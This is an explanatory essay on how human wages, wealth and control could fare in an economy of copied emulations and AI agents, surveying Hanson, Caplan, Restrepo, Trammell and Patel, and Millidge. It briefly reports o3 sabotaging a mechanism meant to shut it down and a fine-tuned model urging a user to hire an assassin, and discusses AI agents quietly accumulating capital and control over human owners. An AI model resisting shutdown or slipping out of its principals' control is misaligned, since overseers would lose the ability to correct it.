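# Human Institutions and Values in an Economy of Fast Digital Minds

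## What fast digital minds are and why they raise the question

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. The literature deals with two kinds. An emulation, or em, is a software copy of a particular human brain that behaves as the original would. An AI agent is a program that takes a general instruction, forms a plan and carries it out with little human supervision. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have asked what would happen to human beings in an economy where such minds did most of the work and made most of the decisions. They ask whether people could keep their property, the protection of the law and a say in government, and what competition would do to the digital minds themselves. In most of the scenarios, firms hire, banks lend and courts enforce contracts much as they do now, and there is no war between humans and machines. Any trouble would arise because a firm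 can duplicate its digital workers as fast as it can get hardware, and because a market of fast minds can change a great deal while a human owner is asleep.

Calling such software a mind does not settle whether it is conscious. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, mostly discuss conscious machines, since their subject is what people would owe to them. The economic questions don't depend on consciousness, because a program that drafts better contracts than a lawyer does can take the lawyer's job whether or not it is conscious.

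### Emulations and AI agents

The economist Robin Hanson's early essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) describes how to make an emulation. Researchers would first learn how each small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells) changes its state in response to signals from other units. They would then take one person's brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond to the world as that person would. Nobody has to understand how the brain produces thought, just as a programmer who knows the language can move an old program to a new machine without knowing how the program works. Hanson later told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulation requires cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans and a signal-processing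 model for every type of brain cell. None of these was good enough at the time, but he expected all of them within roughly a century.

AI agents are made by a different process, which *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes for economists. A developer trains a neural network with hundreds of billions of parameters to predict the next word of a text, then fine-tunes it, for instance by rewarding outputs that human evaluators would score highly. The developer can steer the finished product further with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users generally do not see. Someone might one day ask such an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. To do this, the agent would have to enter into business dealings on its own behalf or someone else's.

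The two kinds of mind differ most in how well their motives are known. An emulation inherits the desires of the person whose brain it copies, including, as Hanson told Horgan, those that no longer serve any function. An agent gets its aims from training, which only approximates what the developer wanted. Hadfield and Koh compare this gap to an incomplete contract between an employer and an employee, since the developer cannot be sure what the agent is optimising.

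### Copying, speed and editing

Whoever controls a digital mind can copy it, edit it and choose how fast it runs. Little or none of this is possible with human workers, and nearly every argument about a digital economy depends on at least one of these three abilities.

Every human lawyer needs decades of upbringing and training, but an emulation could be trained once and then copied. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson described training one emulation as a lawyer and copying it a billion times. Each copy begins with the original's memories and habits and diverges only as it accumulates its own experience. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) thought a population of uploads (the older word for emulations) might double in days or less, because copies have no childhood. Hardware and the money to pay for it would limit this growth.

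Copying also changes who gets the work. Emulations of the best person at a job can fill every vacancy for it, so Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects most wages to go to the copies of about 1,000 people. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) warns that a single agent could similarly gain a monopoly if it builds a very large lead in reputation, because, unlike a busy human professional, it never runs out of hours.

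The same property allows deletion. In *Book Review* (2016) on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes an emulated surgeon whose employer lets her sleep for one night and saves the rested state. A copy operates until it tires, then the employer deletes it and starts another rested copy, so no one has to sleep a second night. Hanson expects such short-lived copies to do most of the work in an em economy.

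Copying does not determine the new copy's position in the economy. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) demonstrates this with a small simulation. Sixteen software providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning skill served eight customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks for four slots of computing time. Under the first set of rules, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and kept its pay. Under the second, the original owner licensed the skill, and temporary programs without accounts did the tasks and then vanished. Under the third, each copy was a successor that inherited its source's commitments but not its bank balance. The technical record of the work was identical in all three runs, but the number of economic participants was 40, 24 and 40, respectively. The simulation shows that the engineering fact of copying does not settle who ends up with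 the money, but it was not built to test which arrangement works best and offers no evidence on that.

A digital mind's speed can be described in subjective time, which is time as the mind experiences it. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human lives 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, and has about six weeks to think while a person sits through a one-hour meeting. For an AI agent that may experience nothing, the same figure can stand for the amount of thinking it does. Hanson treats 1,000 times human speed as typical for emulations. Shulman and Bostrom think speeds thousands of times faster than humans are likely and millions of times faster are possible, because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. That comparison is loose, since one thought may take a great many ticks.

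Hanson argues that the hardware cost of running a digital mind is roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A mind at 1,000 times human speed would then cost about 1,000 times as much per calendar year as one at human speed, but about the same per subjective year, so an employer who pays for speed gets the work sooner but no cheaper. Hanson therefore argues that speed itself would not add much to economic growth. He gives more weight to factories making workers as quickly as they make machines.

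The rule also applies to slowing down. In an example from Slate Star Codex, a year at human speed costs $100 and an emulation has saved $10. It slows itself to a thousandth of human speed, which costs ten cents a year, and puts the $10 in a bond at 1%, which pays ten cents a year. It can continue as long as the bond pays and the computer runs, living through one subjective week about every twenty years. Biological humans are in much the same position relative to a fast economy, except that they cannot choose to speed up.

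AI agents can be edited far more freely than emulations. Hanson assumes that emulations can be given only a limited set of "tweaks", because engineers who copied a brain without understanding it cannot usefully reorganise it. AI developers can retrain a model, reward different behaviour or rewrite its instructions, and Shulman and Bostrom imagine designers giving a mind any preferences they like, even a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. But these changes can have unintended effects. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to insert security flaws into code, and the model then advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. They also ask whether agents will let people alter them, and cite a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down.

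### Capital, labour and selection

In economics, labour is human work, and capital is everything else that is productive, including machines, chips, buildings, land and software. AI does not fit neatly into either category. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), people may own and accumulate AI as they do capital, but it increasingly performs the tasks of labour, which makes it a kind of synthetic worker.

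The capital share is the fraction of all income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. If an economy pays out 60 in wages and 40 in profit, rent and interest, its capital share is 40%. If AI agents owned by people then replace every worker, all 100 is income from capital and the capital share is 100%. If the replacements are instead emulations that earn their own wages, Hanson expects the fraction of world income going to wages to rise. Humans could no longer earn wages in that economy, so a high wage share would not indicate how well they were doing.

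A group's wealth share is the fraction of all wealth it holds, and this share can fall while the group gets richer. If humans own all the wealth in a world worth 100, and later own 1,000 in a world worth 10,000, they are ten times richer, but their share has fallen from 100% to 10%.

Selection is the change in a population that happens, without anyone planning it, when some variants are copied more than others and pass on their traits. If a population starts with equal numbers of two kinds of agent, one doubling every month and the other every two months, then after a year the faster kind has grown 4,096-fold and the slower 64-fold. The faster kind is now more than 98% of the population, so whatever trait produced the difference, whether skill, thrift or indifference to deletion, is nearly universal.

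### Staying rich, keeping control, and lives worth having

Discussions of a digital economy often conflate three questions: whether people stay rich, whether they keep control, and whether the digital population has lives or aims worth having. The answer to one can be good even if the answer to another is bad.

Hanson is hopeful that humans will be rich but expects them to have little control. In his 1994 essay, he tells readers who do not want to become much-copied uploads to get used to the idea of "a rich but marginalized lineage", and in his book he compares future humans to retirees, whom working people seldom rob or kill. Wealth without control may not be safe, though. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) observe that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person,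 one vote or regulate the production of such minds. They add that if wars and expropriations happened as often per subjective year of fast digital minds as they historically have per calendar year, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them.

Human wealth also doesn't determine what the rest of the world would be like. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings to enjoy it. He also distinguishes two ways the kinds of being people value could lose out. They could run out of resources and die, or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, on a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth. Bostrom calls even the second outcome a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. Hanson considers a similar decline in share a fair bargain, because total human wealth rises and,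 in his view, most emulations would be glad to exist. Much of their disagreement is about what the newcomers are like, so knowing how wealthy humans would be can't resolve it.

### From uploads to agents

Hanson wrote in 1994 on the assumption that brain scanning would mature before anyone worked out how to build human-level AI, and argued that cheap copying would then push wages down and put human values back under Darwinian selection. Ten years later Bostrom suggested that such competition might eliminate what people care about, and concluded that only a single worldwide decision-making power could prevent it. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) worked out the emulation economy in detail, from cooling pipes to swear words. He claimed only that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 10% without granting any assumptions.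 One of those assumptions was that AI software would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. Between 2023 and 2026 attention moved to AI agents. Bostrom and Shulman's propositions covered both agents and emulations, Hadfield and Koh surveyed the economics of agents for a handbook on transformative AI, and Gurney and Morstatter began to ask which institutions would suit them.

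The older analysis of emulations applies only partly to AI agents. Its arguments from copying apply to any software that can do a job, but its arguments from likeness to humans do not, and one of those matters a good deal for employment. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson reasoned that emulations are so similar to people that if they are better at some jobs, they are probably better at most. If machines are very unlike people, he argued, people and machines will each be best at many jobs. An AI agent with odd gaps in its abilities might therefore displace people more slowly than an emulation would, as long as those gaps last. Hanson's practical advice, to hold assets and not rely on wages, is the same for both technologies, and a footnote to the 1994 essay recommends it even if AI comes first.

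Present AI agents can be fully copied, and *AI and the Economy* describes their replication as almost instantaneous. Developers can also edit them, though Hadfield and Koh report unpredictable side effects. Agents work faster than people, but the measured advantage is far below 1,000-fold. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that, on tasks where both succeeded, agents took 88.3% less time than people, making them between eight and nine times as fast. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 running on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Ownership is less settled than copying, editing or speed. The credits that agents earned in Gurney and Morstatter's simulation had no link to any outside institution, and the researchers list as an open problem which institutions would have to recognise an artificial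 agent's position before its claims had any force.

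## How copying drives wages down to the cost of hardware

High human wages can last because new workers take a long time to raise and train. Hanson's argument about wages begins with copying, which removes this delay. In an example from Slate Star Codex, Google fills a thousand programming jobs with copies of one very good and hard-working programmer. Rival firms can also copy her or someone equally skilled.

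A copy's running cost is the price of renting its hardware and supplying its energy. As long as a copy's work sells for more than that, somebody can profit by starting another. The new copies take on less valuable work and undercut one another's pay, until the last copy earns just enough to cover its running cost. No other copy can hold out for more, because an employer could replace it with a cheaper one. Wages would fall this far even if most people refused to be copied on these terms, because copies of the few who agreed could fill every vacancy. A human who does the same task equally well can't earn more than a copy's running cost either, because the employer could run a copy instead.

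### An invented example

Suppose a human insurance clerk earns $60,000 a year and needs $15,000 to live on. Software that does her job equally well initially costs $40,000 a year to run, and that cost halves every year while other prices stay the same.

| Years after arrival | Running cost, and the most the clerk can earn | The most she can earn if she does the work of three digital clerks |
|---|---|---|
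| 0 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 3 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 4 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| 5 | $1,250 | $3,750 |

Her pay drops by a third immediately, and during the second year it falls below what she needs to live on. Being three times as productive as a digital clerk only delays this decline by about 19 months. The limit also depends on how much work each does, so if a digital clerk works four times as many hours as she does, she can earn only a quarter of the amounts in the table.

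### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the argument into a standard model of economic growth. He had announced a first version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, in September 1998. Output in the model is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Hanson then sets L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can do human work. This is the key condition of the model, because it makes a machine a complete replacement for a person.

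While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers and U is zero. The wage is then αY/H, so it rises with output per person, and better computers push it up by making human labour more productive. Once computers are cheap enough, investors start buying machine workers, and they keep buying until a machine worker earns no more than an ordinary computer. The wage then equals (I + d) · P, where P is the price of a computer, I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices are falling. The owner has to recover both the interest and the loss in the machine's value. If I and d stay constant, wages fall exactly as fast as computer prices. This result is the same whether investors own the machines outright or lend them the money for their hardware. (Human income from investments could rise quickly in the meantime if people kept their share of the capital.)

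In the model, wages can therefore rise for a long time before they fall, so two centuries of machines raising wages aren't evidence against it.

Growth speeds up in the model because factories can make labour. In today's economy, output pays for machines and machines raise output, but each additional machine adds a little less because the number of people grows slowly. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, human-level AI would remove this limit because output could then buy more workers as well as more machines.

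Hanson's example sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 34.7% a year. Before machine workers, growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

and output doubles every 16 years. Afterwards machines take over labour's exponent of 0.25, so the progress of computers counts for 0.27 instead of 0.02:

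(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

Output then doubles every 18 months.

Hanson calls these estimates conservative, mainly because they assume technology improves no faster in the new economy than in the old one. But he also assumes that factories can produce any kind of capital instantly and that capital never wears out, and both assumptions raise the growth rate. When he lets technology improve with production experience, the results become extremely sensitive to labour's exponent. Cutting it from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. The model therefore gives good reason to expect faster growth, but its estimates of how much faster are unreliable. Hanson also cited his own extrapolation of historical growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two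 years. He stressed that this was very uncertain, and 2025 passed without the shift.

### Could an economy double every month?

Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, gives a much faster estimate based on factory production. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he estimates that machine shops and factories take roughly 1 to 3 months to make machines equal to their own in total mass and similar in quality and variety. He thinks that with further innovation the economy might double every year, month, week or even day.

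Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, quotes two further arguments from the book in his critique on Econlib (2016). The first is that 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. The second is that if the next era outpaces the industrial one by as much as industry outpaced farming, or farming outpaced foraging, the economy would double every week to month. Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book. At that rate the economy would grow 4,096-fold in a year, whereas if it doubled every 18 months it would grow by less than 60%.

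Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, regulation, natural resources and any essential task that emulations do badly, which humans would have to do at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a later exchange, also on Econlib (2016), he said that even if emulations arrive, a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling is generous.

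Hanson replied that people could have made the same objection before farming and before industry. In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that growth rates have twice jumped more than fifty-fold in less time than the economy had previously taken to double. Regulation might delay the start of an em economy, but any city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that faster change runs into more bottlenecks, so an economy that doubles every month would have to overcome them at an accelerating rate.

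Caplan's doubts about the economy doubling every month are better supported than his doubts about fast growth in general. Two earlier jumps in growth are very little evidence for the size of a third, and a factory that reproduces its own mass in machines still relies on mines, power stations and chip plants that may take much longer to reproduce. Forethought, in *The Industrial Explosion*, expects that producing millions of humanoid robots would take years even after someone develops a perfect one. But Caplan bases his one-in-a-million figure on a general distrust of fantastic claims, and he has no model that rules out growth of 10% or 20% a year.

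The wage argument doesn't require the economy to double every month, because the limit on human pay depends on the cost of a digital worker, not the rate of growth. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan himself agrees almost completely with Hanson that intelligent machines will earn only their subsistence, while humans consume far more than that.

### Who gets the surplus if digital workers are owned

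Digital workers' pay falls to their running cost only where equally good minds compete. Where that happens, there seems to be little for an owner to take, which Hanson gives as one reason to expect little slavery among emulations. But suppose a mind costs $40,000 a year to run and does work worth $100,000 that no other mind can do. She can keep most of the $60,000 difference if she is free to quit and to limit her own copying, but if a firm owns her, the firm keeps it. If a rival trains an equally good mind, competition pushes the price of the work towards $40,000 and customers benefit.

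Caplan thinks ownership would matter a great deal. He writes on Econlib (2016) that a worker's credible threat to quit has "massive distributional effects", so a slave earns an owner much more than a free worker would. In a separate post, he argues that most emulations would effectively be slaves. Most people wouldn't see them as human, so the law wouldn't either, and humans would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up to. In his view, the main selfish reason to treat slaves well is that owners don't know how much their slaves can produce. An owner who sets quotas blindly will punish many slaves for missing impossible targets. Copying removes this uncertainty, because the owner can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve and demand the same from all the others. Caplan's historical example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who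 worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly.

Caplan wrote the separate post in reply to *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's review of the economics of slavery on Overcoming Bias. It distinguishes four arrangements. Under full control, the owner directs every action and uses pain to enforce orders, as on a plantation. Under mixed control, slaves make many decisions themselves and keep some of what they earn. Under debt, workers choose their own job and home but owe payments. Under ransom, workers or their associates buy back the rights to their labour. Hanson argues that full control suits simple, easily monitored work, while most emulations would do complex jobs that depend on motivation. For those jobs, he thinks, debt would give investors most of what ownership could. He adds that the first emulations would be scanned from high-earning volunteers, who wouldn't agree to a scan that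 destroys their brains if they expected slavery.

Some of his historical claims are doubtful. He puts slaves at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, but the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as slaves. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), Bradley Hansen objected that some statements in the review were wrong and others open to dispute.

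Peter McCluskey replied directly to Caplan's point about information in a comment under Caplan's post. An owner who checks on workers once a day leaves typical emulations unsupervised for three or four of their own years, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Testing copies shows what they can do on a known task, but is much less useful when the work changes over years that the owner never sees. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector, however many other emulations refused. The outcome therefore depends more on the law than on what most emulations would accept.

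Human workers gain little whether digital workers are owned or free, because in both cases they compete with the cost of running a digital worker. AI agents are already property, so whoever controls a model keeps the difference between its price and its running cost until a competitor offers an equally good one.

### Where human wages could hold up

Buyers sometimes want a human to do the work. The Niskanen Center essay points out that yoga tapes haven't replaced yoga instructors and seem to have increased demand for them. Hanson includes this case in his model, where customers might value the status of being served by a real human. If such jobs keep labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise along with world output. But the human share of output still falls from 25% to 5%, so output per person must grow fivefold before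 wages regain their old level. At this growth rate, that takes about five and a half years.

Wages can also hold up where human work complements what machines do and remains scarce. Hanson's second model has a continuous range of jobs, each of which becomes more valuable when workers or machines do the others well. Computers first take over the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and people move into the rest. Human wages rise as long as plenty of those jobs remain and output grows faster than the population. Wages can keep rising if the human advantage has no upper limit and increases quickly enough from job to job. But if people are at most, say, 50 times as productive as a machine at any job, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in only four years.

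*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a more recent model of how long human work can stay scarce. Its key assumptions are that some finite amount of computing power can do every kind of work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo calls work such as energy production or logistics a bottleneck if, without more of it, either the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, is supplementary, because growth can continue without more of it.

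Firms eventually use computers for every bottleneck task. If only people did one, its output would stand still while the work done by computers kept expanding, and automating it would become more and more worthwhile. Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, a person's labour is worth the computing power it saves. Suppose replacing a nurse takes ten units of computing power and each unit earns $5,000 a year. The nurse earns $50,000, even after the economy's computing power grows a millionfold. Supplementary jobs left to humans pay less than the cost of automating them, since otherwise firms would automate them too. Because output grows and wages don't, labour's share of income approaches zero.

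Wages level off in Restrepo's model but keep falling in Hanson's because the two models make different assumptions about scarcity. In Restrepo's model, only computing power and human skill are scarce, so once the bottlenecks are gone, each extra unit of computing power adds the same amount to output. Under these assumptions, the running cost in the clerk's example would eventually stop falling. Hanson lets computers become cheaper indefinitely and assumes diminishing returns when all inputs grow together, as would happen if land or minerals were limited.

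Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before general AI. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, work as before and produce more than they earned outside it. That can't happen in an economy that is already efficient. But he accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for another scarce resource. The argument also applies only to workers as a group, so individual workers could still earn less.

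In their published reply in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of these assumptions. They doubt that any amount of computing power could replace an athlete, since spectators pay to watch human struggle and achievement. The limit on wages would not apply to such jobs, but Restrepo's growth result still holds as long as computers can do enough of the other work. They also point out that shortages of materials such as rare earth minerals could hold back growth, and Restrepo's conclusion that total wages are protected assumes no such shortage. His comparison starts from an economy with no automation, so moving from partial to full automation could still make today's workers worse off.

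Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep getting cheaper at its old pace. In the data they reproduce, annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, though graphics chips have kept improving for longer. They cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Costs fall at the same rate in the clerk's example, but there the software already costs less than she does, while for many tasks the starting cost of automation is far higher.

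Whether pay falls gradually or suddenly also depends on whether software becomes able to do a job before or after it becomes cheap. If software could have done the clerk's job two years earlier, at $160,000 a year, nobody would have used it, and her pay would have fallen gradually once the cost dropped below $60,000. In the original example, the software is already cheap when it becomes capable, so she loses $20,000 at once. Restrepo finds the same pattern in his model. Wages change gradually when computing power is the constraint, but when the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, a group of workers' wages drop suddenly once software can do the last task that only they could do.

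## Whether people would keep their share of the capital

People who can no longer earn a wage can still live well if they own the machines. When the first digital minds arrive, humans will own all the land, firms, buildings and computers, and the new economy will have to buy or rent what it needs from them. Hanson's hopes for humans depend on this initial ownership. The insurance clerk who lost her pay to cheap software needs $15,000 a year to live on. At a return of 5%, she can live off savings of $300,000. If fast growth raises the return to 30%, $50,000 is enough.

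Hanson nevertheless calls humans in this economy marginalised. Caplan objects to the word in his review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib. He argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ever ran a company, because they would be fabulously rich and "ultimately in charge". In his view, emulations would dominate humans no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. Hanson replied to a reader in the comments that controlling emulations isn't always so easy, and told him to consider how much "control" stockholders have over public firms today.

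Caplan assumes the 90% in his comparison. Whether humans could keep that much depends on how income is divided between workers and owners, who the owners are, and whether digital agents can become owners too.

### Why the capital share could approach 100%

In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless governments redistribute wealth or something like a war destroys it. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an economy run by AI.

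In the past, they argue, capital accumulation corrected itself. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as hammers multiply, each one earns less for its owner and workers earn more. They compare capitalists to the owners of oases in a desert. One owner who digs another well gets richer, but if all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, they earn less in total, because the price of water falls by more than the quantity grows.

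Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives an example in which wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labour. The elasticity is then 2. If it stays constant at some value σ, the ratio of capital income to wages changes in proportion to

(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

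where K is capital and L is labour. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and the amount of capital per worker then quadruples. With an elasticity of 0.5, the capital share falls to 14%. With an elasticity of 2, it rises to 57%, and if capital per worker grows 10,000-fold, it reaches 98.5%. Economists call two inputs gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. Between gross substitutes, the input that grows faster takes a rising share of income.

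The evidence that capital and labour have been complements is good. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. They also note that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarcer input. Capital's share of income in developed countries, they add, has stayed between 20% and 40% for most of the period on record.

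Full automation would turn capital and labor into substitutes. If robots can build, run and repair other robots, an additional robot no longer needs an additional worker, so robots stay useful as they multiply and the share of income going to their owners approaches 100%. Trammell and Patel's fairly weak definition of full automation requires only that machines be able to make every good, or a close substitute for it, and that capital be abundant. People might still work, and their wages might even be very high, but those wages would be a tiny fraction of total income.

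Albrecht, also an economist, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but denies that the share must reach 100%, since it might stop at 70% or 80%. He argues that labour's share can reach zero only if machines replace people perfectly at everything or capital keeps growing without limit. Capital grows without limit only if one more machine always earns enough to cover its loss in value plus the 3–5% a year that savers want in return for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's model is better. If it loses 30% a year and savers want 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, no matter how many already exist.

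A 33% return would be high today but modest if machines could reproduce themselves within months, as Hanson expects. Better chips make old ones obsolete, but they also let the same savings buy more computing power, which offsets part of the loss. Albrecht makes a stronger point when he says that returns might eventually fall because land or some other input runs short. But a land shortage would raise landowners' income, which also counts as capital income. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for about 5% of world income today, and they expect that share to approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the planet.

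Trammell himself gives a better reason to doubt that the capital share will reach 100%. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he called the effect of full automation on the overall capital share ambiguous. People may always want a human ballerina. If they also tire quickly of what machines make, the value of each machine-made good could fall faster than the quantity rises, and most spending would go to humans. As a precedent, Patel mentioned that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy that pays for computing has been falling.

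In the same interview, Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described an experiment on how much people value human work. Buyers offered much more for a one-off art print when a person had made it than when an AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, their offers for the human print fell a lot, while their offers for the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with one artist, and that the 500 copies weakened it.

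Trammell still expects people to spend most of their money on machine-made goods. He imagines a Mongolian in the distant past predicting that people would soon have enough yurts, yoghurt and horses and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and spending on singers stayed negligible. Trammell's own prediction depends on how quickly machines create new goods that people want, and Imas points out that economists lack the consumer demand data to forecast this.

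### Most people own little of the capital

Even if humans kept all the capital, most would start with very little. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. They estimate it is well over 0.9 for ownership of shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

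If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages became insignificant. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise above 0.75, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Most of the gains would go to the owners of firms, and small investors can't buy into many of the fastest-growing ones. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

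Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a scenario in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers. All fortunes then grow at the same rate, and whoever is rich when human work loses its value stays richer than everyone else for good. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen instead, because the rich have access to better investments and tend to save more.

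A fixed distribution could still make almost everyone rich. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagines a government that pays everyone $50,000 a year while investments grow a thousandfold annually. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later. She is far behind a billionaire who has become a trillionaire, but she isn't poor. The example assumes the government makes this payment. Without it, the clerk with no savings gets nothing from the boom, however high returns are.

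The same problem arises between countries. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because they could import machinery and employ underused workers more productively. Once workers add little to production, Trammell and Patel expect incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but foreigners own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

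### How digital agents could acquire capital

If all capital earned the same return, digital agents could never catch up with humans, because they begin with no capital to earn a return on. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Trammell and Patel for assuming that humans will remain the main owners of capital. He agrees that their conclusions follow if humans do, if they keep making sensible investment decisions, and if governments always respect their property, but he doubts all three conditions. He argues that an AI instructed to maximise returns would be the best investor in the world, so if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it.

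Mowshowitz therefore cares much less about inequality among humans. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people owned galaxies, as long as he could enjoy it in peace. He takes inequality seriously only because great wealth brings power.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge explains in more detail how agents might get started. He assumes a peaceful economy in which humans initially own everything, and argues that their ownership would still erode.

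He first argues that what counts as capital changes over time. Before the Industrial Revolution, it was mostly farmland, whose yield was well known. Then factories and railways offered much higher returns, and industrialists who had started with far less overtook landowners. In an AI economy, the most valuable assets might be computing power, AI systems or things nobody has thought of yet. Owners of today's assets would have to recognise the new ones early and pay to switch to them.

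Millidge argues that people who try to keep their share by buying index funds, which hold shares in many established companies, would miss most of the growth during an economic revolution, because that growth comes from new firms. They couldn't buy a small piece of everything either, because no fund holds a stake in every start-up, and some start-ups fund their growth from profits and hardly need investors. Patel and Imas ran into the same problem when they discussed giving every citizen a portfolio of shares. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and an unknown robotics company took over its business.

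But missing the best investments reduces the human share only when a digital agent keeps some of the gain. If a human founder owns the robotics company, wealth has just moved from one person to another. Millidge uses the economics of monopoly to explain how a digital agent could keep some of the gain.

Suppose humans own all the money and lend it to independent agents at 30% a year. An agent borrows $1 million for a project that returns 50%. It pays back $1.3 million and keeps $200,000, which it can invest without asking anyone. To capture that $200,000, the lenders would have to know what each project will earn and charge each borrower a different rate. According to Millidge, feudal landlords could come close to this, because they knew what a field would yield and set the rent to match. Lenders to a new industry can't, because they understand the business less well than the borrower. Even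 if all human lenders acted as a monopoly, some of the gains would go to the agents.

Shareholders might also lose control of firms they still own. Even today, managers know far more about a company than its investors, who each hold small stakes in many firms and have little reason to study any one of them. AI managers would also be smarter and faster than the owners, and better at coordinating with one another. Millidge concludes that humans might lose practical power long before they lost their shares.

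This part of his case supports Hanson's remark about stockholders against Caplan's claim that owners are in charge, but it assumes that the investors have no comparable help. Human owners with agents that reliably worked for them could have those agents audit the managers, and wouldn't have to keep up with the business themselves. If nobody can make agents reliable, the auditing agents are no more trustworthy than the managers.

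### How fast a small leak adds up

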